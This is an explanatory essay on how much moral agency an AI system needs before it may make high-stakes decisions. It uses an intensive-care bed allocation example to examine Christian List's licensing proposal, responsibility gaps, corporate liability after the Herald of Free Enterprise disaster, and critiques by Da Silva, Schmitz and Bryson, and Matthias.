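# How much moral agency an AI system needs before it may make high-stakes decisions

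## What is being asked

Moral agency is the capacity to judge one's own options right or wrong and to act on those judgements. Adult humans normally have it. Software has begun to make decisions that doctors, officials and soldiers used to make, so it is now a practical question whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs some moral agency before people let it make high-stakes decisions. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asked whether society should ever let an AI system make high-stakes decisions on its own if it lacks "at least a modicum of moral agency". A high-stakes setting is one in which a wrong decision can gravely harm someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood, and List leaves society to decide which settings count.

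### One bed, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it tonight. One is 74, has severe pneumonia and has been waiting since noon. The other is 38, came in an hour ago with a blood infection and has two small children. The hospital's software reads both records, assigns the bed and sends the order to the porters without a doctor's approval.

The same software could play a smaller part. If a doctor asks it for a severity score and weighs that score with everything else, it is a tool. If it recommends a patient for the bed and the doctor may say no, it is an adviser. It is a decision-maker only when its output settles what happens, with no person deciding the individual case. The role depends on how the hospital has arranged for the program to be used, so the program can move from one role to another without being altered.

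Advisers of this kind are not new. *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* (2016) describes one that sorted requests for intensive care by priority. On forty cases based on real patients, its rankings agreed well with those of two investigators who had read the full records (a median kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarised a study in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately. Some hospital software already goes beyond advice. Nahass and colleagues studied an alert that itself calls the rapid response team, the clinicians who attend a patient who is getting worse. According to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower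 mortality*, inpatient deaths were lower with the alert, but this association does not prove that the alert caused the reduction. The alert determines whether the team comes, but not what the team does at the bedside or whether a bed is taken from one patient for another.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system advises or decides. In May 2026 the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais moved its hospital admissions onto Core-MG, a platform that ranks waiting patients by severity (Acessa.com, *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*, 2026). Two months earlier the state's news service, Agência Minas, had presented AI in the bed system as help for professionals. After the platform's first month, the agency reported 120,000 admissions and a shorter average wait (*Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*). But the family of a 32-year-old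 woman who died after waiting about five days for an intensive-care bed said that doctors could no longer decide how ill a patient was. They said the platform scored her at 6.8 and would not accept a higher figure. The health department denied that the system had harmed her and said that doctors still oversaw the process. The evidence for both accounts is thin, since both come from the New York Telegraph's *Woman dies after AI hospital delay*, a reprint of a story by the Russian broadcaster RT. If the family is right, though, the platform was making decisions in practice, even though the state had described its AI as an aid.

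### Why prediction is not enough

Suppose that the software in the imagined hospital forecasts perfectly. The older patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving with the bed and a 30 per cent chance without it. The younger patient has a 60 per cent chance with the bed and a 10 per cent chance without it. A rule that favours whoever is likeliest to survive in intensive care gives the bed to the older patient. A rule that saves the most lives on average gives it to the younger, because the expected number of survivors is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, against 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 if the older patient gets it. First come, first served favours the older patient, counting years of life favours the younger, and a lottery could favour either. Better forecasting would not settle which rule to use, because the rules differ over what the bed is for.

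Intensive-care specialists met this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Severity scores and predicted outcomes rest on biological measurements, and *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that such measurements cannot resolve an ethical dilemma. When two patients stood to benefit equally, the Australian health department put vulnerable groups, people with dependants and frontline medical workers first, while an American expert panel suggested children and pregnant women. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) give these examples in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, and they also surveyed the British public. When 525 people were asked to name features that should count in allocating ventilators, 81 per cent named age, and 19 per cent named it when asked what it would be wrong to consider. The instructions had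 used age as an example, which probably raised both figures. A second sample of 505 people tended to count a violent criminal record against a patient, which the British Medical Association's guideline does not include. These disagreements don't show which rule is right, but they do show that anyone who builds the bed system has to take a side on contested values or build something that can.

Perhaps the hospital could take that side in advance and leave only the calculation to the machine. A Spanish hospital did something similar with a committee of people. *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* sets out its criteria: ten-year life expectancy, previous quality of life, the chance of surviving the current illness and, in extreme situations between similar cases, priority for the patient with more years to gain. Software that applied these criteria would rely on the committee's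 moral judgment and might need none of its own. List doubts that this can work in general. His example is a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and damage a parked vehicle. Nobody can write an instruction for every possible situation, so the car has to assess them itself. The Spanish criteria support his view to some extent, since somebody still has to judge whether a 74-year-old with pneumonia and a 38-year-old with a blood infection are "similar cases". Yet many real choices are easier. Where one patient would gain far more than the other by every measure people care about, a good prediction and a simple rule may be enough.

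### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An intentional agent, on List's definition, represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on those representations to pursue its goals. On one reading, even a thermostat qualifies, as List noted in *Group Responsibility* (2019), because it registers the actual temperature, has a target, and runs the heating to close the difference. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to describe agency in terms of several capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser extent. They add that systems which only predict or classify do not usually count as agents, because they take no action. By that standard, a program that forecasts survival is not an agent. But once the hospital connects it to a ranking rule and the porters' order list, it fills the role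 of decision-maker and determines who gets the bed, though it is hardly more of an agent than the thermostat.

A moral agent is an intentional agent that can also judge its options right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. A dog is not a moral agent. It pursues goals cleverly, and its owner can train it to leave the roast alone, but List would say that it cannot judge that taking the roast is wrong, which is why people do not hold it responsible. An adult can ordinarily make such a judgement and act on it. A small child is somewhere in between. A three-year-old may protest that something is unfair but be unable to apply that thought to her own conduct for long. Cases like hers may lead people to treat moral agency as a matter of degree.

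A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it is a moral agent. Kicking the dog wrongs the dog, and neglecting the child wrongs the child, though neither is a full moral agent. The adult is both agent and patient. Smashing the thermostat may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the thermostat. Both patients in the hospital are moral patients, even if one is unconscious and can't judge anything that night. The software could in principle become a moral agent without becoming a moral patient, unless moral agency requires consciousness, which philosophers dispute.

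### What it takes to be held responsible

Even a moral agent is not always a fair target for blame. List gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The entity must be a moral agent, have the information it needs to assess its choices morally (or reasonable access to it), and have the control required to choose between its options. He assumes that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient, perhaps after some fine-tuning.

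The bed system would lack moral agency if it ranked patients by a score and could not recognise that a ranking was unfair, for instance because the score marked a patient down for a disability with no bearing on survival. It would also lack moral agency if it could make that judgement but the judgement did not affect who got the bed. For example, a language model might write a sensible paragraph on why the younger patient should have the bed while a separate scoring routine gave it to the older one.

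The system would lack knowledge if the laboratory had not yet released a blood result that would have reversed the order, and nothing the system could access revealed that result. If the result was in a record the system could have opened, the excuse is much weaker. According to List's 2019 chapter, control requires at least two things: the agent could have chosen otherwise, and its own intentional state, rather than a fluke, made the difference. If an administrator has locked the system to first come, first served, it could not have chosen otherwise. If a network fault swaps the two patients' orders after the system has chosen, the resulting admission is not the system's choice.

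### Causing, blame, answering and paying

Suppose the older patient gets the bed and the younger one dies. People who ask who is responsible may want to know what caused the death, who is to blame, who must answer for it or who must compensate the family. The system's output was at least part of the cause, since the bed would have raised the younger patient's chances from 10 to 60 per cent, but so was the infection. Someone is to blame only if they are fit to be held responsible and did wrong without a good excuse. Answering for the death means explaining the choice to the family, taking their questions and perhaps apologising, and a hospital director can owe them that without having done anything wrong. Under strict liability, which List suggests for systems that cannot be made responsible themselves, the owner or operator pays compensation even if nobody can show fault, negligence or intention.

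These often fall to different parties, and sometimes one of them falls to nobody. List describes a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. The stampede has many causes, but no one is to blame for it. An insurer may pay for a death it did not cause and does not have to explain. In Minas Gerais, one complaint concerned answering. Acessa.com reported that prosecutors told a public hearing in July 2026 that they could not access some of the platform's figures, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a hospital place.

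A responsibility gap is a particular kind of shortfall. List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs when three things are true:

- a "merely minimal agent", something that can act but that people do not treat as a bearer of responsibility, does X;
- no one else is fully responsible for X;
- if a normal human person had done X, that person would have been responsible for it.

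Each clause rules out some cases. If a burst pipe closes the intensive-care unit, there is no gap because no agent caused the closure. There is also no gap if managers knew that the software misread blood infections, switched it on anyway and are fully responsible for the result. The last clause is easy to overlook. When two patients need the only bed, one will go without it whoever decides. If a careful doctor with the same information might blamelessly have made the same choice, the patient's death is a tragedy but leaves no gap.

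List's example from outside computing is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, yet nobody was held adequately responsible in law. With machines, the usual worry, as the philosopher Peter Königs put it (quoted in Champagne 2025), is that the system's autonomy removes people's responsibility, but the system is not enough of an agent to bear any itself. How often this happens is disputed. Andreas Matthias, who described the problem in 2004, thought that makers and operators could not be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they could not predict, but List thinks that unpredictability alone does not excuse them. It also matters which kind of responsibility is missing, because insurance can ensure that a victim's family is paid but cannot provide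 anyone to blame.

### Two questions to keep apart

Whether a system may make a decision is a separate question from whether it can be held responsible for it. A hospital may have good reason to let the rapid-response alert call the team, even though the alert is surely not fit to be held responsible for anything. A passer-by of sound mind is fit to be held responsible, but no hospital would let her allocate its beds. Wanting someone to blame does not make a system fit to be held responsible. List points out that if a hurricane causes enormous damage for which humans bear little responsibility, it does not follow that the hurricane is responsible. The same reasoning applies to the software that chose between the two patients.

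Getting from one question to the other requires a further premise, such as that no person or machine should make a grave choice unless someone can be held responsible for it. The main answers differ over whether to accept that premise and who must be responsible. List would allow an AI system into high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that AI systems neither need moral agency nor can have it, so institutions must place all the responsibility on people. Others would leave grave decisions to moral agents and reserve some, possibly including who gets the last bed, for humans, however capable machines become. The remaining answer is that moral agency comes in degrees, and that a system should be allowed to decide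 more as it shows more moral agency.

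## Allow only systems that can be held responsible, or whose responsibility someone has taken over

List argues for licensing AI systems by comparing them to companies, courts and states. These bodies already make grave decisions without being human, and lawyers have long struggled over whom to blame when one of them does harm. In List's view, sufficiently autonomous machines raise much the same problem, and regulators should treat them in nearly the same way.

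### Groups as agents

List thinks it can be literally true that a company wants higher profits, and not just shorthand for what its managers want. He argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what some organised groups do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. Economists model firms this way, and theorists of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List adds that if we need to credit a thing with some property to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, just as physicists' need for gravity in their explanations is a reason to believe in gravity. It follows that some groups are, provisionally, intentional agents. Workers on strike and crowds of pedestrians are not, because we can explain everything they do in terms of the individuals involved.

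Some critics accept that this way of talking is useful but deny that the agency is real. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's account the most systematic recent one, but also reports the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez's view that groups have intentions only "in an as-if sense". On his view, a company does not gain intentions when a legal system declares that it will treat the company as having them. A regulator may not need to settle this, since it can require a company to have working procedures for reviewing its own conduct whether or not those procedures amount to real agency.

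A group can also reach a decision that none of its members would have reached. In List's 2019 chapter, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
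| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on the three questions separately and derives its verdict from the answers, it finds him liable, although every judge thinks he is not. This makes it awkward to divide responsibility for the verdict among the judges. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about such decisions. If a procedure leaves no gap in responsibility and does not break responsibility into fragments held by different people, it must let one person dictate the outcome.

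### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized within two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The official British summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987), puts the death toll at 193. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. But the inquiry found that no single person in the company had responsibility for safety.

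List says that the shortfall in blame arose because the law did not treat the company as something that could be responsible, though prosecutors did charge the company with manslaughter, along with seven individuals. The case collapsed in 1990 when the judge told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) explains that a company could be guilty only if somebody senior enough to embody it was guilty too, and that the evidence against each such person was too weak. The charges had alleged an "obvious" risk of sailing with the doors open, while the captain's lawyer said the procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings.

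So the company could stand trial, but it could be found guilty only if an individual was guilty. This arguably supports List's argument more than his own version does, because it shows how failings spread across many people could amount to no offence. The Law Commission noted the unwelcome side effect that a company could escape liability more easily the more it spread authority among semi-autonomous managers.

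Parliament changed the rule in 2007. Under the new offence, liability depends on gross negligence in how the organisation runs its activities, and no individual has to be guilty (*Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes*, 2007). Prosecutors may combine the failings of several people (Crown Prosecution Service, *Corporate Manslaughter*). The penalty is a fine, with a sentencing range of £180,000 to £20 million. This is close to what List wants for companies. But the failings of senior managers must still form a substantial part of the breach, so the offence would not cover a company whose software caused a death while its managers all did their jobs properly.

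### From companies to machines

List holds that an AI system is also a new agent once it is autonomous enough, though he does not say how much autonomy that takes. He rejects the objection that people design, build, own and run these systems, so responsibility must ultimately fall on people. Parents do a great deal to make their children who they are, but they do not normally answer for what those children do as adults. In the same way, List argues, an engineer's part in a system's history does not by itself make her responsible for its conduct.

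On List's account, people are responsible for what a system does only to the extent that they have played certain roles. In the hospital with one free bed, a manager who knowingly runs the allocation software has an enacting role. The board that approves it and the regulator that lets it onto the market have authorising roles. The engineers share a design role with whoever decided what the software should do. All of these roles carry duties, such as testing the software properly before anyone relies on it.

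Suppose everyone does their duty: the engineers test the software on thousands of records, the board pays for an independent audit, and the regulator checks the software. Some months later, it begins to mark down patients with a particular disability, in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A doctor who did this would be to blame, but here no person is fully responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. List writes in one place that such gaps are bound to occur and in another only that they seem possible. Other philosophers doubt that there are any.

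List does not declare software responsible merely because doing so would close the gap. His 2019 chapter considers the argument that groups can be responsible because, if only individuals could be, there would sometimes be undesirable gaps. The conclusion does not follow, since morality may simply contain such gaps. A hurricane cannot judge its options and act on that judgement, so it is not responsible for its damage, however little blame falls on people. List also mentions a milder suggestion from the philosopher Hein Duijf, that an intolerable gap is a reason to revise some part of one's theory of responsibility, but the revision might just as well be to expect more of individuals.

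A responsibility gap gives society a reason to act beforehand. If an agent could do grave harm but could not be responsible for it, regulators can keep it out of positions where it might do that harm. List concludes that if the ferry company really was unfit to be held responsible, nobody should have let it run ferries.

### A licence with two routes

List would apply the same test to AI. An autonomous system would need a license for use in a high-stakes setting, and regulators would grant one only if there is evidence that the system is fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does.

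Well-run companies show what fitness to be held responsible might look like. Many have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge what a company has done and get reasons in reply. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who developed the theory of groups with List, calls this openness to reasons conversability. Engineers would have to build something comparable into a machine, and List describes two ways to begin. They could program moral constraints directly, which makes the system easier to check in advance, but moral norms are hard to write down. Or they could train the system on a large set of example decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify before use. A cautious licensing office might therefore prefer machines with cruder moral rules, because it could at least inspect them.

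Transferring responsibility requires someone to represent the AI system. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of company, an "A-corp", that would tie the actions of AI agents to identifiable people. A victim would know which A-corp she had dealt with and could trace it to a responsible human. Something like transfer is already common practice, since *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system yet has legal personhood and that the usual method is to trace what systems do back to legal persons. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, and rejected as remarkable the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. For now, a system licensed because it was itself responsible could not be sued. List would consider giving AI systems legal personhood if that served human interests,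 but he insists that it would not release the people behind them from responsibility.

List also proposes requiring assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that there is money for fines and compensation. An "ethical black box", an idea he takes from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, would continuously record a system's sensor readings and relevant internal states, like a flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident. Where it is unrealistic to make a system responsible, List would fall back on strict liability, which he expects to encourage safer designs and prompt owners to buy insurance. He wants to stop anyone from escaping the consequences of a harmful decision by saying "the algorithm did it".

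These supports serve different purposes, and List does not always distinguish them. Strict liability determines who pays. A full transfer of responsibility seems to involve more, since it might include explaining the decision to a family and accepting blame for it. A company can certainly agree to pay for a future death and to explain it, but it is doubtful whether the company can agree in advance to be to blame.

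### How much is a modicum?

List's summary of the proposal joins its two conditions with "and/or", so meeting either is enough, and the law would not require a system to have moral agency. A hospital could let a system with no moral agency decide who gets the bed, provided that somebody had taken over responsibility for the results.

Other passages are stricter. In his introduction, List writes that regulators should demand that systems in high-stakes settings be engineered as moral agents, and he describes liability transfer as a backup. Right after recommending strict liability for systems that cannot be made responsible, he says society must still decide whether to allow such systems at all if they lack "at least a modicum of moral agency". That decision would be unnecessary if transferring liability were always sufficient.

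The hesitation makes sense if he has two reasons for wanting moral agency. One is to avoid responsibility gaps, and transferring responsibility can help with that. The other is that a system like his self-driving car needs moral judgement to choose well, which an insurance policy doesn't improve.

List doesn't say how much moral agency counts as a modicum. He defines moral agency as a capacity but gives no scale for measuring it and no example of a system that would barely qualify. A program with a single fixed rule against lowering patients' scores because of a disability would behave better than one without the rule, but it is hard to say whether it judges anything. In a footnote to the same sentence, List acknowledges, but does not pursue, a referee's point that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard, so the owner of an AI system might be liable for its unreasonable acts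 even if the system could not respond to moral reasons.

### What a responsible decider would have to be worth

The legal scholar Michael Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring AI systems to be moral agents is too onerous. Hospitals already injure and misdiagnose many patients, and a medical AI system might do better without being a moral agent. Official bodies can check its performance and take it off the market if it proves dangerous. Da Silva also thought that AI able to reason at all was still largely a concept. That view is now dated, but the objection does not depend on it.

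Suppose that, on the same 10,000 cases, doctors would get 5 per cent of diagnoses wrong and a machine 3 per cent. The doctors would make 500 errors and the machine 300. Suppose also that the machine is not fit to be held responsible and that nobody will take over responsibility for it. Under List's rule the hospital must use the doctors, which would lead to 200 more wrong diagnoses.

Each patient in effect accepts an additional one-in-fifty chance of a wrong diagnosis in return for having someone responsible for the decision. If every error does the same medical harm, the exchange is worthwhile only if an error nobody answers for is at least two-thirds worse than one somebody answers for, because 500 divided by 300 is about 1.67. Even this calculation may make the rule look better than it is, because many mistaken diagnoses are nobody's fault. If only 100 of the doctors' 500 errors are blameworthy,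 being able to blame someone for each of those 100 would have to be worth as much as avoiding two errors. Few patients would knowingly accept that trade, though some might value a doctor who can answer for the decision even when it is right.

The comparison can also make the machine look better than it is. If its 300 errors were mostly missed cancers and the doctors' 500 mostly false alarms, the machine could easily do more harm overall. Da Silva mentions medical AI that gave systematically biased results even after training on corrected data, and a total of 300 would not show whether most of the errors fell on one group of patients. Diagnosis is also a favourable case for a machine without moral agency, because there is usually a fact about what is wrong with the patient, whereas no such fact settles who should get the last bed.

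Da Silva's objection therefore succeeds against a rule that every high-stakes system must be a moral agent. It is weaker against List's actual rule, which would allow the diagnostic machine if someone took over responsibility. Da Silva recognizes this and so turns to the transfer of responsibility.

### Paying for errors that are nobody's fault

List set out to put responsibility where it belongs, so Da Silva argues that it seems odd to make someone liable who by assumption is not fully responsible, just so that somebody is liable. The burden could also be very large. Da Silva knows of no accepted form of strict liability for harms on the scale of a mistaken military strike, and points out that even serious failures in food quality do less damage.

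The unfairness looks manageable for a company selling a diagnostic system. Strict liability need not imply blame. The company profits from the system, can insure against its errors and include the premium in its price, and need not apply for a licence if it dislikes the terms. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggested something similar for military robots, a "blank check" responsibility that a person accepts in advance. Da Silva considers voluntary acceptance and replies that regulators would still have to find someone who could justifiably take the role. That reply is stronger for an army than for a medical company, because a junior officer whose superiors tell her to sign for a drone may have little freedom to refuse.

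Strict liability could cause a different problem if it applied only to machines. In the example of the 10,000 diagnoses, if compensation averages £20,000, the hospital would pay £2 million for only the 100 errors that are its doctors' fault, but £6 million for all 300 of the machine's errors. A hospital short of money would have a reason to keep the doctors, although they make 200 more errors. Compensating every wrong diagnosis on the same terms would remove this incentive, because the hospital would then pay £10 million for the doctors' errors.

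Da Silva's alternative, a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI, comes close to that. Victims would receive money without anyone being liable. Da Silva concedes that such schemes may not be available in every setting, but argues that if one works in even a single setting, List's condition should not cover all high-stakes decisions.

People want more than compensation, however. Da Silva's later paper, *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, names blame, compensation and apology as widely accepted functions of holding someone responsible. A woman whose cancer the machine missed might get a cheque from the fund but no explanation of why it happened. Da Silva has a good answer on blame. The paper argues that people should fill a gap only when there are reasons to call on a specifiable person and no other means would do. If everyone took proper care, there may be no such person. But the hospital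 could owe the woman an explanation even if it did nothing wrong, and List's black box would help it give one.

A shared fund may also weaken the pressure on each operator to prevent errors, unless operators with worse records pay higher premiums. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that when a system can take consequential actions, liability must be reflected in preventive controls and in the evidence kept for later review. No-fault insurance can be made compatible with both but provides neither. It addresses List's point about compensation but does not rebut much of the rest of his proposal.

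### Made by people or made up of them

Da Silva's remaining objection is that AI systems are unlike companies. A company is made up of members, and its structure determines which of them answer for it, whereas an AI system has no members. Some medical software keeps changing after it is sold, when its programmers have lost contact with it and the hospital cannot catch every change, so nobody controls it as a board controls a company. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) also argues that the analogy is inadequate, because corporate decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders.

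List had addressed the difference a year earlier, in a footnote responding to a referee. He writes that group agents "coalesce out of human agents", whereas people typically only design AI systems and set them going. He thinks this makes it easier to regard the machine as an agent in its own right. What a company thinks and does depends entirely on what its members think and do, so one may suspect that its responsibility is just the sum of theirs. Results like the one about the three judges are needed to show otherwise. This suspicion does not arise in the same form for a machine, because although people cause its internal states, those states are not made up of anyone's opinions.

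This reply is a reasonable argument that the machine's actions are its own, but it does not help justify the transfer of responsibility and may even make that harder. The less a machine's conduct consists of things that people do, the less obvious it is which people should take responsibility for it. The lack of human members also affects whether a machine is fit to be held responsible. A company can answer a complaint because people in it can understand the complaint. List says that a machine could achieve the same openness to reasons by some other mechanism, but does not claim that any truly conversable machine yet exists.

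Da Silva concludes that the only plausible transfer of responsibility is ordinary corporate liability, in which the people who agreed to be responsible for a company answer for what it produces. In that case AI needs no special principle. List could accept most of this. The law partly determines who answers for a company, as Parliament showed when it rewrote the manslaughter rules after the ferry case, and legislators could create a comparable position for AI, perhaps along the lines of the A-corp. List's licence would still settle the question earlier, because someone would have to accept responsibility before the system was used on any patient. If a patient died, the family would not have to go to court to find out whether anyone had accepted it.

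This rule works only for systems whose owners apply for a licence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI agents that operate with no responsible entity behind them and warns that searching for a human owner or a company may be futile. A hospital can refuse to connect such an agent to its bed system, but it is much harder to keep one out of an open network where agents trade and make agreements with one another.

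## Require no moral agency, and keep people answerable

List would license a system with no moral agency if someone had taken over responsibility for what it does. Some philosophers and computer scientists think people are already responsible, because they build AI systems, choose what the systems do and decide where to use them. On this view, the admission threshold, the least a system must show before it may decide, should not include any moral agency. A hospital could let software assign its last intensive-care bed, as long as the software was reliable and a named person answered for its choices.

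### AI as an instrument

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson compared what computers do with the standard account of human action. On that account, someone acts only if five conditions are met: they have beliefs, desires and an intention to act; they behave outwardly in some way; their inner state causes that behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. The bed software plausibly meets the last four, because its calculations produce an order that helps one patient and harms another. Johnson argues that no computer can meet the first, because an intention to act comes from an agent's freedom, which computers lack.

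Johnson does not treat computers as morally neutral. Unlike a falling rock, a program exists because somebody wanted it to do something. If a hospital's software ranks disabled patients lower, Johnson would examine the designer, the program and the hospital together. Treating the program as an agent on its own makes it easier to overlook the designer and the hospital.

Her argument depends on a claim about freedom that List would not accept, and philosophers disagree about whether even people are free in the sense she needs. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson give a more practical reason in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, the main recent statement of the view. They assume that people hold one another responsible to maintain or improve society. This works partly because humans dislike losing money, rank and liberty, and cannot switch that dislike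 off. An official who would lose her job for taking bribes has a lasting reason to refuse them. Engineers can make a program respond to penalties too, but they, an operator or a hacker can just as easily make it stop. This argument applies whether or not the program is conscious. Schmitz and Bryson add that deleting a harmful program no more holds it responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

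They warn of what they call an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistake something that isn't a moral agent for one. If a hospital tells a grieving family that the AI made the decision, the family may stop asking who bought the software and who approved its ranking rule. A company can encourage this mistake by making its product act like a person.

Dai (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Beyond Personhood*, from premises closer to List's. Dai takes the conditions for responsibility that List and Pettit set out for groups and argues that AI systems fail the control condition. A language model might represent one option as morally better and still be unable to bring it about. Dai would therefore treat a system's behaviour as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting goals settled what it would do. For the bed software, this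 means asking who chose the ranking rule and whether they had the right to.

If high-stakes decisions require no moral agency, engineers need some other reason to build moral machines. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) sets out and criticises five common reasons: the machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason about morality better than people do, and help us understand human morality. Preventing harm is the most important of these in a hospital, but it often requires no moral judgement. For example, a lift door can prevent an injury by reopening when it touches a hand. The claim about better reasoning is harder to dismiss, because a machine that did judge better might treat some patients more fairly than a fixed rule would.

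### What people must do instead

Schmitz and Bryson's first requirement for any government body that uses AI is a clear and just line of accountability from every decision to a human being. In the hospital, this would mean a medical director whose name is on file, and a record of what data the software used and who approved its rule. The director would also need the power to change the software or switch it off, since Schmitz and Bryson think only people with real discretion can fairly answer for a decision.

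Their second requirement is that people can verify that the system works. They don't think this requires understanding the inside of a neural network. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, a reader can check its answer against the documents. Similarly, the hospital's staff could change a patient's address, which should not matter, and see whether the ranking stays the same. They could also compare the software's survival forecasts with what later happened. Such tests can show that the software forecasts accurately and follows its rule, but not that the rule is fair.

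The third requirement is that AI must not damage an institution's ability to carry out the law faithfully or provide long-term stability. Schmitz and Bryson argue, following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, that stability depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks. They correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. If fifty hospitals replaced their admissions staff with the same program, a single flaw could affect all fifty, with fewer people in a position to object.

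Schmitz and Bryson also limit what the machine may decide. They describe AI as the muscles and ligaments of an organisation, increasing what the organisation can do without setting its goals or choosing between contested policies. The hospital's board would therefore have to choose between saving the most lives and favouring whoever is most likely to survive, and the software could only apply that choice.

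### Machines that nobody can predict

These requirements assume that someone can always fairly answer for what a system does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is false for machines that learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. For example, if a woman burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way, she is responsible because she knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because its usual instructions gave her no way to control an explosion.

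A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory, and that a machine which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run very close to their best, any of them can still make an error, and good average performance does not settle who must answer for it.

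Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing this responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests he had come to see it partly as a problem of power.

A hospital can avoid some of the difficulty by freezing its software after testing, so that it assigns beds with the same version it tested. But some patients will still be unlike any in the tests, and the hospital's managers will not be able to predict what the software will do with them.

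### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that people can be responsible for events they could not control once those events had begun. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew that one was possible and chose to drive. Similarly, a hospital manager cannot predict which patients the software will misjudge, but she knows, or should know, that it will misjudge some. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

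The comparison is most convincing when the hospital has been reckless. The driver seems blameworthy because she took a risk she should not have taken. If her doctor had told her, on good evidence, that the seizures were cured, most people would blame her much less. A hospital that has tested its software thoroughly and found it safer than its doctors is more like the driver whose doctor reassured her. It accepted that some patients would die after wrong decisions, but more would have died otherwise. The family can reasonably ask the manager to justify using the software, even though she may not be to blame for the death.

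*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* similarly argues that if society releases machines for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it will have chosen to trust the learning algorithms and do without practices that assign responsibility. Matthias, by contrast, treats the gap as a result of learning machines themselves. On the paper's account, regulators could prevent at least some gaps by barring a machine from use until somebody has accepted defined duties for it.

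*AI and Responsibility*, a 2025 chapter, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, and that the real difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice. List takes the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster as a case in which blame fell short, while the chapter says that several people were morally responsible and that the problem was working out who was responsible for what. If nobody comes forward, a bereaved family may not notice the difference between these two accounts.

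Some of this disagreement is older than AI. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect it to a long dispute about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. People who think being responsible means being someone others may fittingly resent will tend to see a gap when no one is to blame for a death, while those who think it means owing an explanation may see none.

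### Taking responsibility on purpose

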